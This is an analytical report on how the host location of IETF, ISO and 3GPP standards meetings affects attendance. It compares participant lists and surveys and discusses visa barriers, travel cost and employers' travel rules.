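The sample includes Chinese surnames such as Chen and Cheng but not Li, Wang or Zhang, so it is a poor guide to total attendance from China. Comparing the same part of the alphabet at two meetings is fairer than using the sample to estimate that total.

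The United States and Canada together had 157 people in the Montreal sample and 67 in the Brisbane sample, a host-region effect of 157 ÷ 67, or 2.3. Their share of the sample rose from 36% in Brisbane to 57% in Montreal, a ratio of only 1.6, because Montreal was the larger meeting. Both samples happened to include 120 people from the rest of the world, so the whole rise in North America's share came from more North Americans attending.

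Australia's share of the sample rose more than its headcount between Montreal and Brisbane because fewer people came from elsewhere. The Montreal sample had three Australians and 274 others, and the Brisbane sample had 37 Australians and 150 others. The number of Australians was about 12 times as high in Brisbane, but their share was 18 times as high, rising from 1% to 20%. Had 274 non-Australians been in the Brisbane sample too, the same 37 Australians would have made up 12% of it.

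A country's share of attendance can affect its influence even when the number of people it sends stays the same. When a chair asks a room to hum to show support, the volume roughly reflects the share of people in favor, so an American's absence gives more weight to an Australian who would have attended anyway. A larger share of one meeting's attendance matters less on the mailing list.

Within North America, Canadian attendance was almost nine times as high in Montreal as in Brisbane, while American attendance was only about twice as high. Europe's attendance nearly doubled too, although neither meeting was in Europe. Some of the American increase therefore probably came from a shorter flight to a bigger meeting, which Europeans also had, rather than from hosting in North America. In the last two years, at least, the large increase seems to be limited to the host country rather than shared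 across its continent. This is a problem for the IETF's rule of rotating meetings among continents, because a meeting in Montreal may help a participant from Berlin about as much as one from Texas.

These ratios are rough, and the Australian and Canadian counts support nothing more precise than "about tenfold." The Montreal sample included only three Australians, so one more or one fewer would change Australia's ratio to 9 or 18. The two meetings were also 20 months apart, and the IETF grew in that time.

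The lists also contain some evidence on where the extra local people came from. Of the 35 Canadians in the Montreal sample, three had been onsite in Brisbane, five had joined that meeting remotely (one under a slightly different first name), and 27 had not registered for it at all. If remote participants are included, the number of Canadians in the sample rose from 13 to 44, so the host-region effect falls from almost 9 to 3.4. Hosting therefore moved some remote participants into the room and brought in a larger group who had not taken part in the earlier meeting.

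In Brisbane, local attendees tended to work for organisations with an office nearby or an interest in how the internet is run. Eight of the 37 Australians in the sample worked for APNIC, which is based in the city, or for its foundation. Four were from a federal department or the national cyber security centre, and two worked for the contractor that helps run the meeting's network. Others came from internet providers and universities. This partly fits Carpenter's view that a meeting draws local visitors without changing who writes the protocols. But a list of employers does not show who spoke or wrote a draft, and staff of an address registry or network operator may know things that equipment makers don't.

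Onsite participants from China fell from 14 in Brisbane to four in Montreal, while remote participants rose from seven to 11. Of the 14 who attended in Brisbane, three went to Montreal, four joined remotely, and seven did not register, so remote participation replaced less than half of the lost onsite attendance. China hosted neither meeting, so the drop cannot be a host-region effect. The flight to Montreal is longer, but not by enough to explain it. Visas, employers and budgets are more likely causes.

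### What distance does

Andrade and colleagues studied the meetings from IETF 94 in Yokohama in November 2015 to IETF 100 in Singapore in November 2017. They wrote a program that collected the IETF's participant lists, drafts and published documents, and sorted remote and onsite participants by country and continent.

In April 2016 the IETF met in Buenos Aires, its only meeting in South America. More than 250 people from Asia joined remotely, about a third of all remote participation from Asia across the seven meetings in the period. That implies an average of just over 80 at each of the other six, so Buenos Aires had about three times the usual number. Andrade and colleagues thought the long journey was probably the reason.

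That explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare it with the alternatives. Showing that people swapped a trip for a remote connection would require evidence that onsite attendance from Asia fell by a similar amount in Buenos Aires, and the study did not report that figure. Buenos Aires was also only the second meeting with remote registration, so some people may have been trying it out. Across the whole period, the study found no clear relation between the numbers of remote and onsite participants. It suggested only for Buenos Aires that record remote attendance might have reduced onsite attendance.

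Migault set out to estimate how much carbon dioxide air travel to IETF meetings causes, and concluded that the IETF should hold at most one onsite meeting a year. The method also yields a measure of attendance that accounts for how far people have travelled.

It works like this:

1. Take each person on the participant list and assume that they set out from the capital of the country they gave. There are some corrections, such as Sydney for Australia. Americans are split at random between Washington and Los Angeles.
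2. Find a plausible flight to the host city, with its connections.
3. Estimate the fuel burnt. Each kilogram counts as 3.15 kg of carbon dioxide, which the method doubles to allow for the other warming effects of flying, and then adds 0.54 kg for producing the fuel. The total is 6.84 kg.
4. Divide the flight's emissions among its passengers and add up the results for everyone at the meeting.

A participant who lives in the host country's capital adds nothing to a meeting's estimated travel emissions, while one from the other side of the world adds several tonnes. For the meetings from 2008 to 2019, Migault's estimates averaged 2.2 tonnes per attendee with one calculator and 2.7 with the other.

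Travel emissions peaked at the Asian meetings and at Buenos Aires, and these peaks are much less evident in the headcounts. Migault attributed them to the heavy concentration of attendees in North America and Europe, which meant that most took a long flight to a meeting in Asia. If local people had simply replaced distant ones in Asia, emissions would have fallen there, because locals add little to the total. They rose, so before the pandemic a good part of the IETF's regular attendees followed the meetings around the world, and local attendees added to their number.

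That may no longer hold. Brisbane had fewer people onsite than any other meeting in the table, and judging by the samples, about half as many Europeans and Americans went there as to Montreal. Hybrid meetings have made it easier to stay home. Migault's method would be a good test for Shenzhen, because if Chinese newcomers replaced American regulars there, the headcount would be normal but emissions would be unusually low for an Asian venue.

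The measure has its own weaknesses. Placing Americans at random on either coast adds noise for the largest national group, and placing every Chinese participant in Beijing would overstate the distance to Shenzhen for the many engineers who work there. Migault offered emissions as another angle, without arguing that they were a better measure than headcounts. For remote participants, the figure estimates emissions from the flight they would have taken. More people stay online when the meeting is further from where they live. The remote total also peaks at the Asian and South American meetings, which agrees with what Andrade and colleagues found for Buenos Aires.

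### Do local newcomers come back?

If people need 15 to 20 years to understand the IETF well, a rise in attendance from the host region that lasts only a week would do little for a country's influence. It would matter more if some of the local attendees kept coming to later meetings. No study seems to have followed first-time local attendees from one IETF meeting to the next.

Comparing the two participant lists gives a crude check. Of the 37 Australians in the Brisbane sample, three attended the Montreal meeting in person 20 months later, one of them as a contractor on its network team. The other 34 did not register for Montreal, even remotely. By comparison, 41 of the 63 Americans and 32 of the 43 Europeans who had travelled to Brisbane also attended in person in Montreal.

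The comparison understates what the Brisbane meeting achieved. Europeans who flew there for a week of protocol meetings were probably regulars already, so they were more likely to reappear. Montreal is also about as far from Australia as the IETF goes, and some of the 34 may have attended one of the four meetings in between, of which Bangkok was the nearest. Others may write to the mailing lists without attending any meetings. The proper comparison would be between local first-timers and first-timers who had travelled, but the participant lists do not mark who is new.

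Many newcomers of every kind seem to stop attending. If a fifth of the people at each meeting were new, as in Madrid and Vienna, and everyone kept coming, attendance would grow by a quarter from one meeting to the next. It has grown far more slowly. Local newcomers might therefore return just as often as others and still dwindle in number within a year or two.

The IETF's own surveys are inconclusive. Gohil and Mustafa reported 134 first-time participants in Shenzhen, up from 85 in Montreal and 67 in Bangkok. These can hardly be all the newcomers, since Danyliw's 14% of 1,370 registrations in Bangkok comes to about 190. They may be only the newcomers who answered the survey, in which case some of the increase reflects a larger response, with 353 answers for Shenzhen against 244 for Bangkok. Newcomers would still have risen from 27% of the answers to 38%, which suggests that Shenzhen attracted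 an unusually high share of them. Two-thirds of the new participants said they had achieved their goals for the meeting, but the survey did not establish how many planned to attend another or how many were local.

The only longer-term evidence comes from South America. After the Buenos Aires meeting in April 2016, remote participation from Brazil peaked at the next meeting, in Berlin that July. According to Andrade and colleagues, about 60% of those Brazilians were at the University of Pernambuco, which had organised a shared room for 22 people to follow the sessions. Remote participation from Brazil and from South America as a whole then declined until the end of 2017, so the Buenos Aires meeting and the university's group did not sustain it. Andrade and colleagues named time zones, the lack of suitable places to meet, and a shortage of local leaders as obstacles. They counted participants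 by country rather than following individuals, so their totals would not show whether a few people stayed and became useful contributors.

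## What ISO and 3GPP attendance records show

ISO and 3GPP admit organisations rather than individuals, so their public records mostly show which countries or companies took part in a meeting. Few show how many people came.

*Who Develops ISO Standards?* (Morikawa and Morrison, 2004) is the fullest comparison of ISO venues. It covers seven annual plenaries of TC 207, the technical committee that writes the ISO 14000 standards on environmental management. These were held in Kyoto in 1997, then San Francisco, Seoul, Stockholm, Kuala Lumpur, Johannesburg and, in 2003, Bali. The attendance lists give each participant's country and, except for San Francisco, employer. Morikawa and Morrison, who worked for the Pacific Institute, a research organisation in California, sorted the 2,560 participants at the other six plenaries into groups such as industry, government and standards organisations. They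 could not do the same for other committees because ISO had no consistent record of attendance across its 188 active committees.

### Who came to the environmental committee

| Region | Share of P-members | Share of participants, 1997–2003 | Participants ÷ P-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30% | 43% | 1.4 |
| Western Europe | 23% | 28% | 1.2 |
| North America | 4% | 12% | 2.9 |
| Central and South America | 16% | 7% | 0.4 |
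| Africa | 15% | 3% | 0.2 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 9% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Oceania | 3% | 2% | 0.7 |

A ratio of 1 in the last column would mean that a region's share of participants matched its share of member countries. The six plenaries with full lists averaged about 430 participants. At that size, each of the three North American P-members sent an average of about 17 people to a plenary, and each of the 11 African P-members sent about one.

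Asia's share is harder to interpret, because four of the seven plenaries took place there. Morikawa and Morrison reported that host regions sent more delegates than usual, and thought that this probably explained most of Asia's surplus. They did not put a figure on the effect, but their averages allow a rough check. Suppose that all the plenaries were the same size, and that Asia supplied 30% of participants, its share of P-members, at the three held elsewhere. To reach 43% overall, it must then have supplied about 53% at the four it hosted:

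(4 × 53% + 3 × 30%) ÷ 7 ≈ 43%

Asia's share would have been 1.8 times as high at home. But if Asia supplied 40% elsewhere, it needed only 45% at home, and the effect almost disappears. A 40% share elsewhere is plausible for some countries. In a 1997 survey by the consultancy ICF, Japan and South Korea said they took part in all or nearly all of TC 207's committees and working groups, while China said it took part in fewer than half.

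### Does hosting help an under-represented region?

Morikawa and Morrison concluded that holding meetings in under-represented regions is an effective way to raise those regions' participation. The TC 207 attendance lists support this only weakly, because only one of the four plenaries, in Johannesburg, was held in a region that sent far fewer people than its membership would suggest. The other three were in Asia, Western Europe and North America, and none of these regions as a whole was short of delegates.

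According to the same study, Africa's attendance stayed small for all seven years. If its 3% share held at the six plenaries with full lists, Africa sent fewer than 80 people to them in total. Even if half of those went to Johannesburg, they would have made up about a tenth of a typical plenary. Hosting may well have doubled or tripled African attendance for a week, because the usual number was so small. But no lasting rise showed up in Bali a year later.

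Total attendance fell after 2000, and the last three plenaries were all in developing countries. The paper attributed most of the fall to the committee finishing many of its standards. This is reasonable, since people stop coming when their document is done. The drop was steepest among North Americans, who also had the longest journeys to Kuala Lumpur, Johannesburg and Bali. The attacks of September 2001 and the Bali bombing of October 2002 may also have put some people off flying. Seven meetings are too few to separate these causes. If attendance from rich countries was falling anyway, a host region's share would have risen even if it sent no more people than before.

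The venue also seems to have affected which sectors delegates came from. Industry's share fell at the last three plenaries, while the shares of government and standards organisations rose. Morikawa and Morrison suggested that this was because developing countries tend to send officials, but wanted more years of data before calling it a trend. Most delegates from the less developed regions came from national standards organisations, while more than half of those from North America, Western Europe and Asia came from industry and consultancies. A plenary in a poorer country may therefore add more people who administer standards than people who will have to apply them in a factory.

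ISO's water committee, TC 224, had a similar imbalance. ISO created it in late 2001 to write standards for drinking water and sewerage services, which supporters argued would help people in poorer countries who lacked a good water supply. None of the committee's P-members from less developed regions sent anyone to its first plenary, in Paris. Argentina, Malaysia, Malawi, Morocco and Nigeria sent participants to the second, though Malawi and Nigeria were not P-members. South Africa was a P-member but does not appear among the countries that attended.

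Morikawa and Morrison did not say where the second plenary took place, so the improvement is not evidence that the venue made a difference. At that plenary, the committee's French chair proposed that each industrialised country sponsor a developing one, and France then paid for Moroccan delegates to attend later meetings.

France had 26 of the committee's 91 registered delegates, twice as many as either the United States or Japan. Hosting the first plenary may have raised that number, but two of the world's largest private water companies were also French and had reason to send people wherever the committee met.

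### ISO's membership gaps today

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of ISO venues since 2004. More recent figures cover committee membership and delegation size. In the 2025 World Bank survey, national bodies in low-income countries took part in 7% of ISO's active committees, compared with 84% for those in high-income countries. The gap is widest for complex products. Low-income countries make up 1.4% of the member countries in the average information technology committee, compared with 13.1% in food and agriculture.

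The same survey shows that poorer members often join a committee without sending anyone to its plenary. In 2024, the average national body in a high-income country took part in 228 committees and sent about 2.3 plenary delegates per committee. The average in low-income countries was 20 committees and fewer than 0.5 delegates per committee. These ratios are approximate because the committee counts include committees of the IEC, ISO's sister organisation for electrical standards. The make-up of delegations is similar to what Morikawa and Morrison found. Staff of the national body account for 49% of delegates from low-income countries and 13% from high-income ones, where most delegates come from companies.

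The largest change since 2004 has been China's rise. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (United States Studies Centre, 2024) counted 465 Chinese P-memberships in ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 763 in 2024, more than any large Western country had. China's leadership posts (committee secretariats and working group convenorships) rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023. The wealthy countries of the OECD still held 84% of these posts, and all other countries apart from China held about 4.5%. The report attributed China's rise mainly to its economic growth and its output of patents and research. This fits Carpenter's argument about the IETF that participation follows technical capacity, but the report did not examine where committees met.

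Committee membership doesn't show whether meeting location affects who takes part, because a country can join a committee and vote without sending anyone to meetings. Membership also doesn't reflect delegation size. As the United States Studies Centre pointed out, China might send one delegate to each committee while Germany sends five. Iran is the clearest example of why membership is a poor measure of access. Its participation in ISO committees has grown by 149 positions since 2017, the year the United States first tried to bar Iranians from entering, which could be misread as a sign that Iranian experts had become freer to travel.

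ISO had reserved places for Africa on an advisory group on social responsibility, but in 2004 the African representatives missed more than half of its face-to-face meetings. A human rights organisation's representative attended none, for lack of staff and money, and resigned.

A delegate's nationality also doesn't always show whose interests they represent. The United States Studies Centre gave the example of an American company with experts in several countries, who could each join a different national delegation while the company paid for their time and travel. If the venue kept one of them from attending, their delegation might lose a member while the company remained well represented.

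### Where 3GPP meets

3GPP rotates its meetings by country. According to its guide *Hosting a Meeting*, a working group should not meet in the same country more than once a year or twice in a row, unless everyone who plans to attend agrees. Under the same guidance, meetings should be in an airport region with at least 50 flights a day and two major airline alliances, which rules out many smaller cities.

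3GPP's public records show the resulting pattern. The organization compiles its voting registers from attendance, and each register lists a group's last six meetings. Three registers cover CT1, which works on the protocols between phones and the core of the network; RAN3, which works on radio networks (3GPP, 2021); and the plenary above CT1. The 2025 plenaries on services and system design add four more venues: Incheon (*TSG SA Meeting #107*, 2025), Prague (*TSG SA Meeting #108*, 2025), Beijing (*TSG SA Meeting #109*, 2025) and Baltimore (*TSG SA Meeting #110*, 2025).

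| Region | Meetings | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 7 | Sophia Antipolis, Vilnius, Lisbon, Sorrento, Athens, Ljubljana, Prague |
| East Asia | 7 | Kunming, Osaka, Sapporo, Xi'an, Chongqing, Incheon, Beijing |
| North America | 6 | Montreal, West Palm Beach, La Jolla, Reno (twice), Baltimore |
| Elsewhere | 2 | Chennai, Gold Coast |

This is close to the IETF's equal division among three continents, though 3GPP's rule mentions only countries. This is probably because 3GPP is a partnership of seven standards organisations, two from Japan and one each from Europe, North America, China, South Korea and India, and these organisations and their members host the meetings. Africa and South America have no partner, and none of the 22 meetings took place there. Organisations from elsewhere can join through one of the partners. Botswana's communications regulator joined through ETSI, the European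 partner, but the registers don't list it at any of CT1's six meetings or the six plenaries of CT1's parent group.

3GPP does not always keep to one visit per country. RAN3 met twice in the United States and twice in China within six meetings. ETSI's *Meetings* lists the core networks and services working groups at the same Prague conference centre in both August and October 2026.

### One working group at six venues

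The 3GPP (2018) register for CT1 shows which members attended each of the group's six most recent meetings. The table counts members whose names begin with A to S, grouped by the partner through which they joined.

| Partner's region | Montreal | Kunming | Osaka | Sophia Antipolis | West Palm Beach | Vilnius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 19 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Japan | 11 | 7 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
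| North America | 8 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Europe | 64 | 31 | 44 | 45 | 42 | 44 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| India | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 114 | 69 | 88 | 70 | 80 | 78 |

The host-region effects are modest. The Japanese partners had 13 members present in Osaka and an average of 8.6 elsewhere, a ratio of 1.5. The Chinese partner had 17 members present in Kunming and an average of 12.8 elsewhere, a ratio of 1.3, but more of its members attended in Montreal than in Kunming. An average of 9 North American members attended the two meetings on their own continent, compared with 7.5 at the other four, a ratio of 1.2.

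China's members made up 25% of those present in Kunming and 15% elsewhere, but their number rose proportionally less than their share. The share was higher largely because Kunming was the smallest meeting and drew less than half as many members of the European partner as Montreal did. Australians' share also rose faster than their numbers at the IETF's small Brisbane meeting.

These figures count memberships rather than people, and large companies hold many. Qualcomm, the American chip designer, has 13 in this register. Its Japanese subsidiary was present in Montreal, Kunming, Sophia Antipolis and Vilnius, but not in Osaka. Presumably its engineers signed in under different subsidiaries at different meetings, perhaps to keep several subsidiaries eligible to vote. The partner through which a member joined is therefore a poor guide to where its delegates live. This can also be true of smaller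 members, since the Canadian operators Bell Mobility and Rogers both joined through the European partner.

Organisations with only one or two memberships are better evidence. KDDI and SoftBank, two of Japan's biggest mobile operators, attended only the Osaka meeting out of the six. Bell Mobility came only to Montreal and West Palm Beach, and Rogers only to West Palm Beach. The agencies that run the emergency services' radio networks in Germany and Finland came only to Vilnius. 3GPP's (2019) register for the plenary above CT1 contains similar cases. C-DOT, the Indian government's telecoms research centre, attended only in Chennai, and the Australian Attorney-General's Department only on the Gold Coast.

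Nearly all of these occasional visitors are network operators or public bodies. The big equipment makers, including Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei, were represented at all six CT1 meetings. A nearby venue therefore seems to bring in organisations that use the standards, while equipment makers attend wherever the meeting is held. This partly supports the view that employers decide who takes part. As in Brisbane, though, the local visitors may have had practical knowledge that equipment makers lack. KDDI and SoftBank had not gained a vote in CT1 by November 2018, so one visit let them speak but gave them little formal weight.

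### The data for a proper estimate

No published study appears to have estimated how much the choice of venue affects attendance at 3GPP meetings, though the data exist. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron and Gupta, 2018) describes a database of meeting attendance, technical documents, chairmanships and votes, which Baron and Gupta opened to academic researchers in March 2018. Gupta worked for Qualcomm, which helped to fund the research centre where Baron worked. These ties matter little for the attendance figures, which come from 3GPP's own meeting reports.

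In a 2015 working paper, Baron and Gupta combined the reports of 825 working group meetings between 2005 and 2014 into 93,327 attendance records, or about 113 people per meeting. They started in 2005 because fewer than a fifth of the earlier entries name the person's organisation. They merged subsidiaries into their parent companies, so Qualcomm's 13 memberships in the registers count as one firm. They suggest using the data to study how meeting location affects which firms take part, but do not attempt it.

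An estimate could work as follows:

1. Give each parent company a home region. The membership list for 2014 already contains the location of each company's headquarters.
2. For each company and working group, count the people it sent to each meeting.
3. Compare the meetings in the company's home region with those elsewhere in the same year, so that the company's size and its interest in the subject stay roughly constant.
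4. Average the differences across companies, separately for operators, manufacturers and public bodies.

Comparing each company's attendance across meetings would remove much of the uncertainty in the registers, but it would not show which engineers had needed a visa. Headquarters are also a crude guide to where engineers are based when a company has laboratories on three continents. Higher attendance would not necessarily mean more work on the specifications either. Of the 492 companies and other organisations that attended at least one meeting, 161 never submitted a document.

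### India, online and at home

India's record shows how participation can grow without a change of venue. 3GPP met mostly online from spring 2020 until mid-2022. *3GPP Update for SGN TP#27e* (Mittal, 2022), a presentation for India's standards partner, TSDSI, reported how many people had taken part in 3GPP meetings and how many documents they had contributed, apparently for TSDSI's own members.

| Period | Meetings | Participants | Contributions | Participants per meeting | Contributions per meeting |
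|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 113 | 717 | 196 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 2021 | 93 | 738 | 196 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| January to April 2022 | 37 | 345 | 214 | 9.3 | 5.8 |

Participation per meeting rose by 25% between 2020 and 2021. Mittal gave 17%, using a 2021 average of 7.4, but the totals in the same presentation give 7.9. The members submitted more documents in four months of 2022 than in either 2020 or 2021.

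Most of the growth in Indian attendance came while the meeting format stayed the same, so something other than the format was probably driving it. One possible cause is the effort to merge 5Gi, India's own variant of the 5G standard, into 3GPP's version, which TSDSI was discussing with 3GPP at the time. Online meetings spared Indian engineers the visas and air fares, but the figures cannot show whether this raised attendance, because they start in 2020 and include almost no in-person meetings for comparison.

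It is also unclear how much of this participation came from Indian organisations. In the 2018 register for CT1, every member that attended through TSDSI was a local subsidiary of a foreign company: Ericsson, Huawei, Intel, Nokia, Qualcomm or Samsung. The Indian operators, universities and government bodies on the register attended none of the six meetings. If the same companies supplied most of the participants in 2020 and 2021, the growth reflects multinationals expanding their Indian teams.

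In August 2025, 3GPP's five working groups on radio technology met in Bengaluru. TSDSI, the host, told its members that they could take part without the cost and effort of international travel. 3GPP counted more than 1,500 experts onsite. TelecomTalk's *India Hosts 3GPP RAN Working Group Meetings on 6G Standardisation in Bengaluru* cited an official release that called this the highest participation ever in a 3GPP working group meeting. That can be true only if the comparison is limited to a narrow set of groups, because 3GPP's *Mobile News* reported more than 1,900 experts at a joint meeting of 16 working groups in Maastricht a year earlier.

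A large crowd in Bengaluru does not by itself show a host-region effect, because most of the delegates may have flown in. The official release reported that more than 50 countries were represented but did not give the number of Indian delegates. 3GPP publishes participant lists for some meetings, such as the spreadsheets for a radio working group's October 2025 meeting (3GPP, *Participants List*, 2025). Comparing the Bengaluru list with lists from meetings in Europe and China would show how many more Indian delegates attended when India hosted, and whether they came from Indian organisations or from multinationals that already attended everywhere.

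## What keeps people away: visas, employers' travel rules and cost

Attendance lists don't record why people stayed away. After several meetings, the IETF asked remote participants why they had not travelled and let them select as many reasons as applied.

| Reason for joining remotely | San Francisco, July 2023 | Prague, November 2023 | Brisbane, March 2024 | Vancouver, July 2024 | Montreal, November 2025 |
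|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel cost too much | 63% | 60% | 75% | 47% | 38% |
| Could not take a week away | 36% | 42% | 39% | 23% | 31% |
| Preferred to join remotely | 19% | 29% | 16% | 11% | 20% |
| Could not get a visa, or found it too difficult | 15% | 4% | 5% | 26% | 11% |
| Did not want to go to this location | 17% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 9% |

The IETF (2024) published the first four columns after the Vancouver meeting. Its Montreal survey reported each reason as a share of all the reasons ticked, so the last column recalculates the figures as shares of the 45 remote participants who responded. If some of them skipped the question, the real shares are higher. Small differences mean little, because each column covers only 45 to 64 people and the IETF changed the wording of the cost question between surveys.

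Cost was the most common obstacle at every meeting. Only two or three people mentioned visas in Prague or Brisbane, but 14 of 53 did in Vancouver, a difference too large to put down to chance. So the number of people with a visa problem depends heavily on the host country. San Francisco stands out because one remote respondent in six did not want to go there, two years before the dispute over the 2026 meeting.

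### Visas, from 2008 to 2026

About 30 people from China missed an IETF meeting in the United States in November 2008 because they could not get visas. The number is second-hand, from an attendee who heard it from colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The attendee added that getting into China was never simple either.

The visa trouble before the IETF's 2014 Honolulu meeting came to light because some of the people affected sat on the nominating committee. The IETF found the 25 other cases only by polling the Chinese participants who had registered, so it could not reach anyone who had given up before registering. A couple of days before the meeting, several people were still waiting for visas, including a member of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's technical direction.

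The US entry ban of January 2017 barred nationals of Iran, Iraq, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. CIO's *Trump immigration halt casts dark cloud over next IETF gathering* (2017) described it as a ban on residents of those countries, but it also affected Naeem Khademi, an Iranian-born researcher who lived and worked in Norway. Khademi had attended IETF meetings in the United States before, but expected an Iranian passport to rule out the next one, in Chicago. The IETF's participant lists record whatever country people give, so Khademi's absence would probably have appeared as one fewer participant from Norway.

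The IETF knew of at least 50 people who could not attend its July 2024 meeting in Vancouver in person because their visa applications, though made within the recommended time, had not been answered. Governments' published refusal rates, a common measure of how open a country is to visitors, would not have counted these people because Canada had not refused them. Sanctions caused a smaller complication. IETF LLC's *LLC Board Minutes* (2024) listed five people under "OFAC List", after the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, presumably because an American organiser has to check its registrants even when the meeting is in Canada.

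IEEE 802, the committee behind the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, was also meeting in Canada that summer and discussed how to help its members get visas. IEEE 802's *VISA INFORMATION* (2024) gave members the Canadian immigration department's instructions for entering the country to attend an approved event, ahead of the November session in Vancouver. The IETF (2025) put a special event code in its invitation letters for the following year's Montreal meeting.

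Visas were blamed by 26% of remote respondents for the Vancouver meeting and 11% for Montreal, which would be consistent with the code having helped. But the drop is from 14 people to five and could be due to chance. The Montreal survey also asked onsite participants how they had entered Canada. Of the 184 who answered, 138 lived there or needed no visa, 19 already had one, and 27 had applied for one. Five of those 27 had found the process slow or difficult. Nobody reported a refusal, but the IETF asked only people who had entered Canada.

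In June 2025 the United States announced new travel restrictions, initially on 19 countries, ten of them in Africa, with exceptions and varying severity. MESA's *Advisory on Travel Ban and Annual Meeting Accommodations* (2025) describes the response of the Middle East Studies Association, an academic society. The association let speakers from the listed countries present remotely, but it could not afford a fully hybrid meeting or get out of its hotel contract. It chose Toronto for its 2027 meeting, where Canadian visa rules apply instead of the American ban.

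Daley had described the same trade-off after Vancouver, in the IETF LLC's reply to a participant. He wrote that both countries had caused significant but different visa problems, and that as long as the IETF had to meet in North America, the best it could do was alternate between them.

Total onsite attendance in San Francisco would be a poor measure of the American ban's effect. Probably few of the IETF's regular attendees hold passports from the listed countries, so excluding all of them would hardly change the total.

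American border policy can also keep people away from meetings held elsewhere. The IETF LLC's board gave several reasons for keeping San Francisco, including feedback from participants about trouble getting back into the United States after a meeting abroad. A foreign engineer who lives in California on a temporary visa may find a San Francisco meeting the safest of the year, while someone from outside the country may find it the riskiest. Moving the meeting abroad helps the visitor but makes attending riskier for the engineer.

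### Counting the people who did not come

During the Vancouver meeting Toerless Eckert, a participant, asked the organisers how many people had registered and requested a letter of invitation but had not checked in. He thought this would be a good first estimate of the people lost to visa problems. Daley's reply gave no such number. Even with it, the gap between letters and arrivals would be hard to read, for several reasons:

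- Some letters go to impostors. When it opened registration for Shenzhen, the IETF (2025) reported a growing number of attempts to obtain letters by people with no connection to its work. The IETF cancels registrations that it finds to be fraudulent and reports them to the visa authorities. Some of the impostors pay with stolen credit cards.
- Some genuine letter-holders miss the meeting for other reasons. In the week of the Vancouver meeting, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted flights.
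- Some people apply for a visa without a letter. PCMA's *Do International Attendees Seeking Visas Need Letters of Invitation?*, from a trade association for conference organisers, quotes a US State Department notice that an invitation letter is not a factor in its decisions on visitor visas.
- Deterred participants never ask for a letter at all.

Impostors and stranded travellers make the gap too large, while people who applied without a letter or gave up make it too small. Nobody can know in advance which error is bigger.

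The IETF's usual count, based on refunds to people who switch from onsite to remote, has a similar weakness. The IETF's *Terms and Conditions* also allow people to cancel altogether, and the count would not include anyone who cancelled after failing to get a visa.

To keep impostors out, Daley wanted to give letters only to people who had paid. The organisers therefore changed the registration system to let people register for two meetings at once and apply for visas earlier. They were also testing early letters for people with a good record of attending in person, starting with larger organisations that send several attendees. Regulars at big companies would benefit first, although independent newcomers probably need the extra time more.

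Small samples are another problem. In March 2017, days before the IETF met in Chicago, a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for the web, held a two-day meeting there with about 40 people. According to the staff member in charge, one person who wanted to come could not get a visa in time, but would have had the same trouble a year earlier. In *visa situation... worsens?*, an email thread about the coming IETF meeting, Roach (2017) concluded that the new US policy had affected 0% of participants, though he admitted that the sample was small.

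How much does a zero out of 40 rule out? Suppose that the policy really kept away a proportion *p* of everyone who wanted to attend. The chance of finding nobody affected in a random group of 40 is then:

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰

The chance that a group of 40 would contain no cases falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 5%, the usual cut-off, when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%. So if the ban had kept away 7% of people, about one in 20 groups of 40 would still have contained no cases. At a meeting that 1,000 people wanted to attend, 7% is 70 people. By the same reasoning, the one case of ordinary delay is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

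The calculation favors Roach because it assumes that the web group was typical of people who attend standards meetings and that everyone affected by the ban told the staff. A head count at a meeting also leaves out anyone who stayed away. The IETF's survey found about 32 people living abroad who had skipped the Chicago meeting because of US travel restrictions, although the sample was not representative.

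Another participant in the thread expected the IETF to have hard data on the Monday of the meeting about how many attendees had failed to cross the border. Richardson (2017) replied that this count would leave out people whose visas never arrived and people who had not bothered to apply after an earlier refusal. Others with limited travel money and no patience for the process would go to that year's meetings in Prague or Singapore instead. Richardson did cross the border, but had been anxious about it.

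The available figures are enough to estimate the attendance lost at the IETF's 2024 Vancouver meeting. The proceedings list 813 onsite and 571 online participants (IETF, 2024).

1. The lower limit is the 50 people known to have applied in time without getting an answer. If they had all come, the meeting would have had 863 people onsite, so visa delays cost it at least 6% of its potential onsite attendance.
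2. Of the remote participants in the survey, 14 of 53 gave visas as a reason. Applied to all 571, that is about 150 people, or 16% of potential onsite attendance.
3. A sample of 53 leaves a wide margin. Allowing for it, the number lies between about 90 and 230 people, or 10% to 22%.

The estimate of 150 could be too high, because people with a visa grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey. Some who cited visas also ticked other reasons and might have stayed at home anyway. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out everybody who did not join remotely. The IETF had 1,537 registrations for Vancouver but 1,384 participants, on-site and remote combined, and some of the 153 who registered but did not take part may also have lacked visas.

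Visas do not fully explain the low attendance, whatever the true number of visa cases. Eighteen days before the meeting, registrations were about 350 below Prague's, according to the IETF LLC's minutes. Even 150 visa cases would account for less than half of that gap.

### Employers' rules

A visa problem usually keeps one person away from a meeting, while an employer's travel rule can keep away everyone on its payroll, whatever passports they hold. The IETF's meetings depend on employers, who paid for 158 of the 233 people who answered the funding question in the Montreal survey. About nine in ten of those 158 attended in person, compared with two of the 23 people who relied on a fee waiver.

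The rules differ in what they prevent:

- A ban on a destination keeps staff away from one host country, but they can go to the next meeting.
- A device rule lets staff travel but not with their usual laptop or access to company systems, so they may not be able to do their normal work at the meeting.
- A spending freeze rules out every meeting that requires a flight.

Rotating meetings among countries helps when an employer bans travel to a particular destination, because few employers ban every host country, but it doesn't help when an employer freezes travel spending. A company can send someone else if one engineer fails to get a visa, but not if it has forbidden the trip.

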